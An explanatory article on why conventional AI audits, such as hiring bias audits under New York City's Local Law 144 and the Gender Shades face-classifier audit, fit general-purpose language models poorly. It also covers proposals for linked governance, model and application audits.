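# Why existing AI audits fall short for general-purpose language models

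## What an AI audit is, and how a general-purpose language model is put to use

An AI audit is a systematic, independent examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, that ends in a report to people who rely on the result. An employer may want one before letting software rank job applicants, and a regulator may demand one afterwards. Most audit methods were developed for systems with a single job, but a general-purpose language model can be put to many uses. One company trains it on a very broad collection of text, and other organisations adapt it to their own purposes, including some that nobody foresaw during training. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, argued that existing audit procedures fail to address the problems such models raise. Judging that claim requires knowing what auditors do and how a model gets from the company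 that trains it to the people who use it.

### What counts as an audit

Mökander and colleagues define auditing as systematically gathering and evaluating evidence about an entity's actions or properties, then communicating the results to stakeholders. The auditor must be independent of whoever is being audited. The entity can be a piece of software, a company, a procedure or a combination of these.

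*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two activities that an audit can include. Verification confirms a specific claim, such as a company's figure for the computing power used in training. Evaluation measures or characterises a property, such as how often a system gives wrong medical answers. Either becomes an audit when it gives outsiders assurance, meaning grounds for believing that a company's statements are accurate or that its systems meet a standard. A test score that a developer measures and publishes itself is therefore not an audit, even if the test is good. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023), a review of the field, adds that the auditor needs a baseline fixed in advance, which may be a law, a technical standard or the organisation's own policy.

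Assurance is weaker than a guarantee. Accountants use the term "expectations gap" because the public tends to believe that a clean audit rules out fraud, while the auditor has promised only reasonable assurance. Brundage and colleagues apply the term to AI, where it is at least as easy to misunderstand what an audit promises.

### Where AI auditing came from

The word "audit" comes from the Latin *auditus*, a hearing, because Roman officials examined accounts by listening to them. Mökander traces the modern practice to a British law of 1844, the Joint Stock Companies Act, under which company directors had to show investors accounts that an auditor had checked. Shareholders could not watch the managers of a large company at work, so they relied on someone who could inspect the books. Safety auditing grew out of British workplaces in the same century, where injury and death were common and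 unions later pressed for ways to hold employers to account. Similarly, laboratories such as Underwriters Laboratories test products and certify them against safety standards. The Underwriters Laboratories mark now appears on 22 billion products a year.

AI auditing also descends from the audit study, a type of field experiment in the social sciences. Researchers prepare applicants who match in every respect except one, send them to real employers or landlords, and compare the responses. In a well-known 2004 study, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious CVs, varying whether the name sounded white or Black. CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks.

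*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed applying this method to software, and later writers commonly treat it as the start of the field. It opens with the case of SABRE, the flight reservation system that American Airlines owned and travel agents across the United States used. The airline set the display to list its own flights first, even when they were longer and more expensive than the alternatives. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board responded with a rule that let anyone request the ranking criteria and their weights.

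Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosing an algorithm's code would be enough for modern platforms, because a large algorithm is too complicated to interpret by reading it and its behaviour depends on its input data. They proposed four alternatives to reading the code: surveying users, sending automated queries, running programs that pose as users ("sock puppets"), and recruiting real people to run set queries and submit what they see. They thought the last was the most promising, partly because American computer-misuse law made automated querying legally risky. They also observed, importantly for language models, that some algorithms may misbehave only with a particular dataset or in a particular application, so that any discrimination comes from the combination and not from the algorithm alone.

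AI audits draw on earlier practices with different aims. Accountants' audits exist largely to reassure, whereas audit studies try to expose wrongdoing, usually without the subject's consent. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) noted in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* that people use "algorithmic audit" somewhat loosely, for a variety of methods. Two reports that are both called audits may therefore have little in common.

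### Kinds of audit

A few distinctions help in reading any such report. Take a firm that uses software to score CVs.

A compliance audit compares the software with a fixed rule. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, forbids employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. In a risk audit, auditors look for whatever could go wrong and check whether anyone is controlling it. Financial auditors moved towards risk audits in the 1980s, when clients began to expect advice on business risks as well as a check of past transactions.

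Auditors may work inside or outside the organisation. Internal auditors see more, but they may side with their colleagues, and management can ignore them when their advice threatens the business. Outsiders are more credible but usually see less. Mökander and colleagues call any independent outsider an external auditor, while Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, use "external" only for outsiders the organisation hires and "third-party" for regulators, journalists and non-profits that it does not hire.

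Audits also differ in what they examine. A governance audit examines an organisation, including who is responsible for what, how staff test their systems, and what they do when a test goes badly. A technology audit examines the system itself, often by feeding it many inputs and studying the outputs. Testing the CV software could show that it marks women down, but finding out why generally requires examining the organisation. For example, the developer may have assembled an unrepresentative training set and had no procedure for noticing. Outsiders can sometimes run an input-output test without permission, but a governance audit depends on the company's cooperation.

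Audits also differ in timing. An audit before release can prevent harm but has to anticipate how people will use the system, while an audit after release can draw on what has happened. The latter may be a snapshot of the system at one date, or it may be continuous, monitoring the system for as long as it runs. Mökander and colleagues found in 2023 that most AI audits were snapshots. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still described outside assessments of the most capable systems as "one-off snapshots with unknown shelf-life".

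Audits also differ in how much access the auditor has. Cen and Alur liken an auditor with black-box access to someone who is allowed to crash-test a car, and an auditor who also has the model's internal parameters to someone who is allowed to inspect every component. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) divides access into finer levels and adds a category for information about how the developer built and deployed the system.

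| Access | What the auditor has | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Freedom to choose inputs and see the outputs | Running test sets; trying by hand to provoke failures |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind each output | Searches for failures that use those probabilities as a guide |
| White-box | The full system, including its internal parameters, and the ability to train it further | Study of internal mechanisms; stronger automated attacks; further training to bring out dormant abilities |
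| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documentation, the developer's own test results | Tracing a fault to the data or to a decision in development |

More access of one kind does not make up for a lack of another. An auditor with every document about a model's training still could not predict exactly how the model behaves because, as Cen and Alur point out, the same data or the same procedure can produce models that behave quite differently. They conclude that an auditor must at minimum be able to query the trained model. Somebody also has to decide which version the auditor queries, since a finding about one version may not hold for another. Brundage and colleagues distinguish the production version, with all its safety measures in place, from versions with most of those measures removed, which help an auditor see what the model can do when it does not refuse.

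### How a provider makes a model

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units. The strengths of the connections between units are called weights, and training adjusts them. The company that trains the model and makes it available is called the provider. Most leading providers publish little about how they train their models, but *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents six models from a university institute in Abu Dhabi, along with their data, code and intermediate versions.

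The largest of the six was trained in three stages. In pre-training, the model learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. This stage used most of the computing power and gave the model most of its knowledge. Mid-training continued the same task on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, and increased the amount of text the model can take in at once from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens.

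Post-training, which took 13.3 days, then prepared the model for particular kinds of work. The team trained five copies to specialise in search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while declining questions the model cannot answer. Each copy practised in a simulated environment where a program scored its results, and training reinforced whatever succeeded. The team merged the five sets of weights into one, tested the merged model, and trained it on demonstrations aimed at the remaining gaps. The result is a file of weights, about 758 gigabytes in size, that does not determine what people will use the model for.

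### One model, three uses

People rarely use a model in this bare form. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, distinguishes the model from the system around it. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing, web access and links to other software. The company that builds the system may not be the one that trained the model. A business can put its own name on a customer-service chatbot that runs on someone else's model.

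A deployer is an organisation that uses a provider's model in its own product or decisions, and an application is what it builds. To build one, the deployer has to adapt the model, which it can do in several ways. Suppose that an employer, a clinic and a software company all use the same model from one provider.

To screen CVs, the employer fine-tunes the model, which means it continues the training on a small set of its own examples, here past applications and the scores recruiters gave them. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the employer's model is now slightly different from the provider's. The examples also reflect whatever habits the recruiters had.

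The clinic sets up the model to answer patients' questions without changing its weights. It writes a system prompt, a set of instructions included in every conversation, which tells the model to discuss only the clinic's services and to direct emergencies to the telephone line. It also connects a collection of leaflets. When a patient asks a question, ordinary search software finds the relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. A filter checks each reply and blocks any that recommends a dose.

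The software company, which wants code, also keeps the provider's weights, but it gives the model tools to read and edit the company's files and run tests, and lets it try again when a test fails. This makes the application an agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human involvement. It can make mistakes in what it does to files as well as in what it writes in replies.

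Each application therefore runs in its own configuration, which consists of the model and its prompts, filters, documents, tools and settings. The clinic and the software company use identical weights but share almost nothing else. A fair test of the CV screener would compare how it treats different groups of applicants. A test for the clinic would check whether the answers are medically sound, including when a worried patient describes the symptoms badly, and a test for the software company would check whether the code contains security holes. Configurations also change, for example when the clinic replaces a leaflet or the provider issues a new version of the model, and the application may then behave differently.

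The provider knows how it trained the model but may never learn that a clinic is using it, let alone what the leaflets contain, while the clinic knows its patients and leaflets but cannot see the training data. Mökander and colleagues therefore distinguish three things an auditor might examine: the provider's organisation (a governance audit), the model before it is released or adapted to a particular use (a model audit), and each finished application (an application audit). Brundage and colleagues focus on the companies that develop the most capable models because, they argue, an improvement there reaches many applications at once. They hold that an audit of a deployer is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model, and they accept that high-risk settings need their own assessments.

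Suppose an outside auditor with black-box access to the provider's model asks it ten thousand questions in March and reports that it rarely gives biased or dangerous answers. The provider publishes the report, and the employer, the clinic and the software company each read that the model they use has passed an independent audit. But the auditor tested only the provider's weights, under the instructions and filters in place that month, and did not see the employer's fine-tuned screener, the clinic's leaflets or the tools used by the software company's agent. It is therefore unclear which of these systems the audit's findings apply to.

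## How a conventional audit works on a single-purpose system

Suppose a retailer buys software that reads job applications and picks who gets an interview. It does nothing else. Last year 400 men and 300 women applied, and the software picked 120 of the men and 66 of the women. An auditor who wants to know whether it disadvantages women can start by comparing the selection rates, which are 30% for men and 22% for women.

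The selection rate is the share of a group that goes forward, here 120/400, or 30%, for men and 66/300, or 22%, for women. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. For women that is 22/30, or 0.73, so a woman who applied was about 73% as likely as a man to get an interview. The auditor needs only a record of who applied and who went forward, not the software's code, and anyone with the same record can check the result.

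### What Local Law 144 requires

If the retailer hires in New York, New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires its bias audit to test for disparate impact, which occurs when a practice that looks neutral screens out one group more than another. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) gives the formulas in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023).

The auditor has to calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Black women. The combinations can show larger disparities than either category alone. In the rule's example of about 2,570 applicants, women have an impact ratio of 0.979 and no racial group falls below 0.84, but Black men are at 0.806 and Native American women at 0.789.

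The last figure is unreliable because it rests on 17 women, seven of whom went forward. If one more had gone forward, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rule lets an auditor leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, as these women do. The auditor must justify the omission and still publish the group's numbers. Gemma Galdon Clavell and Rubén González Sendino, who work for the auditing company Eticas.ai, want this exemption removed. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), they point out that several of the city's smaller communities fall below 2% of its population, so auditors can omit some of the people the law is supposed to protect. Removing the exemption would produce more ratios as unreliable as the one above, unless auditors also collected records over a longer period.

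The data should normally be historical, meaning records of real applicants whom the software has assessed. An auditor may use test data instead if there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, but the city has not defined "statistically significant". Auditors may also pool records from several employers that use the same software. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, those employers need not have used it to fill the same type of job. Nobody may guess applicants' race or sex from other information, such as their names.

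The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the software, and cannot work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city keeps no list of approved auditors. Before using the software, the employer must post on its website the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each category, each category's selection rate and impact ratio, and the number of people the auditor could not categorise.

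Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. The retailer could publish its 0.73 and keep using the software without breaking the law, because DCWP states that it requires no specific action in response to a result. It requires only the audit, the publication and notice to candidates, though federal, state and city laws against discrimination still apply.

Some auditors think an audit should go further. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, by Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), draws on the experience of BABL AI, a company that performs audits under the law. It argues that an external audit needs public criteria and a definite outcome, such as pass or fail, so that readers can act on it. Audits under the city's rule give readers a set of ratios but no standard for judging them.

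### The four-fifths rule

The usual standard is the four-fifths rule, under which an impact ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The retailer's software would have needed to pick six more women to reach 0.8. The rule comes from guidelines on employee selection that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies issued in 1978. The agencies needed a practical way to decide which employers to look at first.

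Under EEOC (2024), agencies will "generally" treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, but this threshold was never a legal definition of discrimination, and there are exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can count if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small, or if a recruitment drive brought in an unusual set of applicants.

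The ratio does not account for how many people applied, which matters when the numbers are small. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, compare two firms that each select 30% of men and 20% of women. Both have a ratio of 0.67, but the first had 100 applicants of each sex and the second had ten, so the second selected only three men and two women. If it had selected one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have indicated bias against men.

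Courts therefore tend to ask how likely such a gap would be if both groups had the same underlying chance of selection. For the retailer, a standard chi-squared test puts that probability at about 2%. Chance is a poor explanation of the gap, but that does not prove discrimination. Raghavan and Kim explain that showing such a disparity is only the first step in an American disparate-impact case. The employer can then show that its selection method is related to the job and necessary to the business. Even so, the applicants can win if they identify a less discriminatory method that would serve the employer as well. A ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for them to succeed.

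A good ratio does not prove much either. Software that selected applicants at random would score close to 1.00 in a large enough pool, even though it ignored their qualifications. The ratio also covers only the step the auditor measured. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino note that a model's scores may show who ranked highly but not who was hired after several rounds of interviews with people.

Federal support for the rule is weakening. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the 1978 guidelines are based on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. The EEOC has since asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Local Law 144 also takes its race and sex categories from an annual federal report on employers' workforces. The EEOC voted 2–1 in December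 2026 to discontinue that report, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The city's impact ratio formula does not depend on the guidelines, but it is unclear what will happen to the categories.

### When the software gives a score

Many hiring tools give each applicant a score, such as 64 out of 100, and the employer decides what score is high enough, so the auditor has no selection rate to calculate. The city's first draft rule compared groups' average scores, but DCWP changed the method after public comments. Under the final rule, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of its members above that median. The impact ratio is this rate divided by the scoring rate of the highest-scoring group. In DCWP's example of a tool that scores "culture fit", 54.3%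 of men and 44.7% of women are above the median, which gives women a ratio of 0.82.

This in effect assumes that the employer takes the top half of its applicants, but the retailer took 27%. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that a single threshold can miss large differences elsewhere in the distribution. They work for Holistic AI, which sells auditing services, but anyone can check the mathematics.

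In one constructed example, two groups have normally distributed scores with the same average, 50, but different spreads. Suppose the standard deviation is 6 in group A and 14 in group B. Half of each group scores above 50, so the official ratio is 1.00, meaning no difference between the groups. If an employer interviews only people who score above 60, about 5% of group A and 24% of group B pass, a ratio of 0.20. With a cutoff of 40, 95% of group A and 76% of group B pass, so group B is at a disadvantage instead. The official ratio is still 1.00 in both cases.

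Filippi and colleagues also examined real scores for 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company that had trained ten models and passed anyone who scored above 50. They checked each model for differences by gender and by ethnicity, which made 20 comparisons. The official method, which uses the median score, agreed with the company's own cut-off in 16 of them. In the other four, the two gave results on different sides of the four-fifths line for at least one group, and in three of those the median method missed a disparity that appeared at the real cut-off.

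One proposal is to calculate the ratio at every possible cut-off, then report either the average or the share of cut-offs at which it is at least 0.8. An auditor who knows roughly what proportion of applicants the employer rejects can give more weight to the cut-offs near that point. This weighting improves the measure, but the auditor needs to know how the employer will use the scores, and a vendor whose customers each set their own cut-off may be unable to provide that information.

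### An audit that led to better products: Gender Shades

Hiring audits rarely check whether the software made the right decision, because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed. Some other systems give answers that an auditor can mark as right or wrong. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that labeled photographed faces as male or female. The products came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sold its version as Face++.

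Existing collections of test photographs were poorly suited to the question because most of the people in them had lighter skin, about 80% in one well-known collection and 86% in another. Buolamwini and Gebru built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They labelled each portrait by gender and by skin type on a six-point scale from dermatology. Then they ran the portraits through each product and counted the errors.

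Overall, the products were right between 88% and 94% of the time, but their accuracy varied widely by skin tone and gender. They almost always labelled lighter-skinned men correctly, while two of them mislabelled more than a third of darker-skinned women.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

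| Product | Error for lighter-skinned men, first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | Not tested | 22.5% |

The companies named in the first audit improved a great deal, and a drop in error rate from 34.5% to 4.1% is far too large to be due to chance. The two newcomers, Amazon and Kairos, had error rates like those of the original products. This suggests that public exposure made a difference, but the comparison was not a controlled experiment. Amazon and Kairos may have differed from the named companies in other ways, and there are no earlier figures for them. The named companies also knew what kind of test to expect, and a classifier that does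 well on formal portraits could still do badly on blurred or badly lit photographs.

The audit had several advantages. Each product performed one task, and every photograph had a label to check the answer against. The researchers did not need access to the code. They could send the same photographs to one version of a product and later to its replacement to see what had changed. When they found a fault, they knew which company to name, and that company could retrain its classifier.

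### Seven assumptions behind these audits

Both the hiring audit and *Gender Shades* depend on conditions that are easy to overlook, because single-purpose systems usually come close to meeting them.

1. The system has one stated purpose. The retailer's software picks people to interview and a face classifier returns a gender label, so an auditor knows what to test and what would count as a failure. Hiring audits already stretch this a little when they pool records from employers filling different jobs. Software that treats men and women alike when it screens warehouse workers may not do so when it screens accountants.

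2. The auditor knows the population of inputs. Last year's applicants are a reasonable guide to next year's if the retailer is still advertising similar jobs in similar places. A sample from somewhere else can mislead, as the older collections of mostly lighter-skinned faces did. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suspect from the demographics in some published audits that the data did not come from New York, and they recommend limiting the data to the past 12 months and to hiring relevant to the city.

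3. The auditor can count the output. An interview decision, a score and a label are all easy to tabulate. The city's rule applies only to software with what DCWP calls a "simplified output", such as a score, category, recommendation or ranking, and it leaves out tools that merely transcribe or translate text. If the software wrote a paragraph about each applicant instead, the auditor would first have to decide which paragraphs were favourable, and another auditor might decide differently.

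4. There is an agreed standard. *Gender Shades* had a correct label for each photograph. The hiring audit has only a rule of thumb, which courts do not treat as decisive and which the federal government is now abandoning, but at least everyone can calculate the same ratio and see which side of 0.8 it falls on. Lam and colleagues hold that audit criteria should be clear enough for an auditor to form an unambiguous opinion about whether a system meets them.

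5. The version stays fixed. Last year's records describe the software that made last year's decisions. The city's rule lets an employer rely on an audit for a year, and it sets no earlier deadline if the vendor updates the software in the meantime. That is reasonable for a product that rarely changes. When the makers of the face classifiers released new versions, the old error rates no longer described what customers were buying, and the researchers had to run the test again.

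6. One organisation both answers for the system and controls it. Microsoft was publicly responsible for its classifier and was also able to fix it. Hiring software fits less neatly, because the city holds the employer responsible for getting an audit and not the vendor, although only the vendor can change the software's code. But the retailer still has some control, since it can ask the vendor for a correction, stop using the software or buy a different product, and there are only two companies to deal with.

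7. The system behaves the same way in the test as in use. Historical records satisfy this almost automatically, because the decisions that the auditor counts are the ones that real applicants received. A face classifier, similarly, has no reason to label a photograph differently for a researcher than for a paying customer. The greater risk in these audits is that a company hands over misleading records. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suggest that regulators pick a small random sample of audited systems and run them again alongside the developer and the auditor, to check that the data came from the system in operation.

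## The argument that general-purpose models undermine existing audits

The retailer's hiring software had a defined task, a pool of applicants and a city rule that set out the calculations. A general-purpose model that nobody has adapted yet has none of these, and Mökander and colleagues base their argument on that difference. They reviewed 126 documents and held more than 20 interviews with researchers, auditors, developers and policymakers. They did not audit a model, so they can identify where existing methods should have difficulty but not how often they do.

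### The argument in steps

A functionality audit checks whether a system's purpose is legal and whether the system serves it. The purpose of CV software is obvious. But an employer, a clinic and a software company can use the same general-purpose model for different jobs, so an auditor of the model has no single purpose to check.

An impact audit measures how a system's outputs affect people, so it can't be done until people are using the system. After release there are many effects to measure, but they occur in applications that the provider may know nothing about.

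A compliance audit needs a rule, and most rules apply to one sector or one kind of decision. Employment law covers an employer's CV screener, and medical regulations may cover a clinic's assistant. Neither gives an auditor a standard for the general-purpose model before someone has turned it into a screener or an assistant.

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion from how developers test systems. The developer of a single-task system has examples with known answers, trains on most of them and keeps the rest for testing. That test has an obvious target, it covers the kind of input the system will receive, and another evaluator can repeat it. A general-purpose model is trained to predict text, but few people care how well it does that. Evaluators therefore test broad abilities such as reasoning,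 often with multiple-choice questions, but Wang and colleagues call the link between those scores and real tasks "often quite tenuous". The scores also depend on how someone prompts or fine-tunes the model.

An evaluator who repeats a test with the same weights, questions and settings should get much the same score. But deployers will use other settings, so their results may differ.

This reasoning holds for the unadapted model, but not for everything built on it. Once the employer has fine-tuned its CV screener, an auditor again has a specific purpose, a set of applicants and a rule to work with, and can calculate an impact ratio as for any other hiring software. The argument therefore shows only that nobody can use existing audits to approve a general-purpose model once for all its applications.

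But some applications have no single purpose. People ask a public chat assistant for recipes, legal advice and homework help, so an auditor who waits until after release still has no complete list of its uses.

### What the seven claims rest on

Mökander and colleagues make seven claims about how to audit language models. Only some of those claims follow from the fact that a model can be adapted to many uses.

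| Claim | Main reason given | Does it follow from adaptability? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Checking compliance is not enough | Standards are scarce, and sector rules do not fit a model with many uses | Partly |
| 2. Auditors must come from outside | Competition gives companies reason to ignore their own auditors | No |
| 3. Providers and auditors must cooperate | Providers have the expertise and control access | No |
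| 4. Auditors must examine the organisation as well as the technology | Some faults, such as badly chosen training data, are best dealt with at the source | Partly |
| 5. Technical audits need significant changes | Existing methods suit systems with one function in a known setting | Yes |
| 6. Audits of the model itself have a key role | Providers know little about how others will use it | Yes, with a further assumption |
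| 7. Some auditing must continue after release | Models show emergent abilities, and some keep learning | No |

Claim 5 is central to the argument. Auditors developed technical audits around tasks like reading X-rays or detecting corporate fraud, where they know what a correct result is. Mökander and colleagues accept that existing governance audit methods seem to work for companies that develop language models, so their criticism of existing procedures is mostly about technical audits.

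One of the two reasons for claim 1 is weaker than it was in 2023, when standards for language models barely existed. There are now rules for providers, and Brundage and colleagues list California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI among them. An auditor can check whether a provider follows these rules, but that would not show whether its model is fit to answer a patient's questions, so the point about adaptability still stands.

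The claims about outside auditors and cooperation concern companies' incentives and expertise, so they would apply equally to a company that makes face classifiers. The call for cooperation is also in some tension with *Gender Shades*, which found serious faults without inside access, and companies later corrected them. An auditor who works closely with a company may also become less independent of it, a concern that Mökander and colleagues call reasonable but do not resolve.

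Claim 4 is just as true of single-purpose software, but faults are harder to trace in an adaptable model because the organisation that chose the training data may have no contact with the one that uses the model.

Claim 6 depends on the assumption that a weakness in the model predicts a weakness in the application. A provider cannot foresee every use, so an auditor should document the model's limits and pass them on to deployers, but this helps only if the assumption holds. Mökander and colleagues recognise this, and recommend that auditors choose characteristics that are "predictably transferable". But the more adaptation changes a model's behaviour, the less an auditor can expect to transfer. Model audits are worthwhile if adaptation changes a model enough that each application needs its own audit, but not so much that the earlier results become irrelevant. Only experiments can show whether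 that is the case.

The reasons given for claim 7 are the weakest. Emergent abilities are those that larger models have and smaller ones lack, which does not mean that a single model gains abilities after release. As for learning, Mökander and colleagues concede in a footnote that a model with fixed weights does not update itself when it uses new input to make predictions.

There are better reasons to continue auditing after release, and they would hold even if no model ever learned from its users. Configurations change, and a memory feature may carry details from one conversation into the next. Users may also discover an ability that the auditors missed.

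### Three audits that inform one another

Mökander and colleagues propose to link governance audits of providers, model audits and application audits, so that each supplies information the others need.

In the governance audit, the auditor reviews the provider's procedures and assembles a record of the model's development, including its intended purpose, training data, design choices and tests. This requires access to documents, premises and staff. The provider's management gets the full report, while regulators and deployers may get selected parts.

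The model audit should cover at least four characteristics: performance on a range of tasks, robustness to unexpected input, truthfulness, and information security, which here means how hard it is to extract training data from the model. An auditor who doesn't know the model's purpose has two options. The first is to examine something that does not depend on the use, such as whether the training data are complete and consistent. The second is to test the model on many possible uses and combine the results, giving some more weight than others. Choosing those weights still requires the auditor to guess what people will do with the model.

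In an application audit, the auditor first checks whether the application's purpose is legal and falls within the uses the provider intended, then studies its effects on people before and after release. Some risks can only be assessed at this level. For example, what counts as unjust discrimination varies with the setting and the jurisdiction, so a model audit cannot establish whether anyone has suffered discrimination, even if it exposes biased training data.

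The clinic example shows how the audits should connect. Suppose the governance auditor confirms that the provider has listed permitted and prohibited uses, and the model auditor reports that the model often gets drug doses wrong. The clinic's auditor can then check that answering patients is a permitted use and that the filter blocks replies about doses. If wrong doses still get through, the provider uses the clinic's records to improve the model and correct its documentation. At the next governance audit, the auditor checks that the provider has a procedure for this.

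All of this depends on people sharing information. The clinic may not want to report its failures, and the provider may not want to tell customers about its model's weaknesses. Mökander and colleagues accept that the scheme works only if those responsible at each level want good governance or have an incentive to provide it. They would make governance and model audits obligatory for all providers but use application audits more selectively.

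They also admit three limits. One is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 subject areas and gives a percentage score, but a model that scores well may still be unreliable in a specialised field. Fairness is even harder to measure because it has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy at once. And once a score becomes a target, developers may find ways to raise it without improving what it was meant to measure.

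Checking whether a test is valid is also difficult. One method is to alter the test and see how the results change. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, applied this method to five safety tests and two models, then examined their own work for errors. They found that technical details readers never see can create a conclusion. None of their results met all six of their requirements for confirmation. This small case study suggests that auditors cannot settle doubts about a test simply by adding another round of testing.

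The second limit is that the proposal does not settle who should do the auditing. Private firms could do it, as in accounting, but they might hesitate to criticise the companies that pay them. A government agency would be more independent but probably slower. Industry bodies, non-profits and international organisations could also do it. The question was still largely unresolved at the end of 2025. Brundage and colleagues found then that only a few developers took part in outside assessments, all voluntarily, and that evaluators relied on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

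Finally, some harms occur even when the technology works well. For example, a model that translates well may put translators out of work. Making the model worse would be a poor solution, and Mökander and colleagues leave such problems to social and political reform.

### Right about a part, wrong about the whole

Even a careful audit can mislead if readers think it covered more than it did. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, in which someone examines one part of a company or system and draws a conclusion about the whole. They describe four kinds.

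The first, portfolio blindness, occurs when an auditor examines a company's best-known system and readers assume the rest are similar. A developer may also run research models, previews for business partners, versions fine-tuned for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The main product may deserve its good report while one of these poses a much greater risk.

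Configuration drift can make an audit report out of date even if the model's weights stay the same. The company may relax a filter, connect a new tool or change which model handles which requests, sometimes for only some users or at certain times of day. The report may also be inaccurate from the start if the auditor tests a trial version without confirming that it matches the one customers use.

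A third error is to assume that a system is safe if each of its parts is safe. A model may refuse a harmful request in one conversation but contribute to the same harm in another, or as part of an agent that makes a long series of tool calls. Testing the model alone underestimates this risk. It can also overestimate the risk from a model that has worrying abilities but runs behind strong controls.

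The last kind concerns security. A company may protect its public service with passwords, usage limits and monitoring, but store its weights carelessly. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without those protections. At least two leading AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues.

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of how the components of an AI system can together produce a bad result. An employee tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and working late, and another firm's software classifies the combined text as a crisis. A language model then writes a reply suited to a crisis, and the employee ends up with a formal report on file because of ordinary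 stress.

Each component may have worked roughly as its maker intended. An auditor who tested only the language model would not see the database or the classifier. One who tested the whole chatbot might notice too many formal reports but could have trouble finding the cause, because different companies control the components and each sees mainly its own. Publishing the model's weights would not help much with the software around it. Neumann and Singh do not measure how common such failures are, so the example shows only that both usual kinds of audit can miss the explanation.

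Not all of these errors are unique to general-purpose models. A company that sells CV software can also have a neglected second product or an unlocked server. Drift and bad combinations are more specific to general-purpose models, because adapting them largely means adding instructions, documents, filters and tools.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should focus mainly on the company as a whole, including its computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models and systems. This approach would address portfolio blindness and poor security. It would help less with drift and bad combinations in applications, since deployers make many of the relevant changes.

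### The case for auditing uses and leaving models alone

If so much depends on the application, perhaps auditors should examine applications instead of models. Wang and colleagues make the best scholarly case for a similar position, although they write about regulation in general, not only audits.

The argument begins with the claim that harm depends on how a model is used. One model may write children's stories that are unsuitable for children, draft legal documents that cite nonexistent cases, and produce code with security holes. These uses share mostly technical features, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it, which are of little help in identifying any of these harms. Rules for the model therefore tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

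Law is also specific to uses. Employment, medicine and copyright each have their own rules, precedents and experts. An auditor who examines a CV screener can rely on decades of employment law, and a rejected applicant knows which employer to complain about. Legislators also seem to think in terms of uses. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble*, a review of AI bills in American states, found that most of the bills do not regulate how developers build AI systems.

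Courts are also reluctant to hold the maker of a general tool responsible for what others do with it. Wang and colleagues point out that telephone makers are not liable for crimes people plan over the phone. A language model provider can likewise say that it could not have foreseen a particular clinic's mistake.

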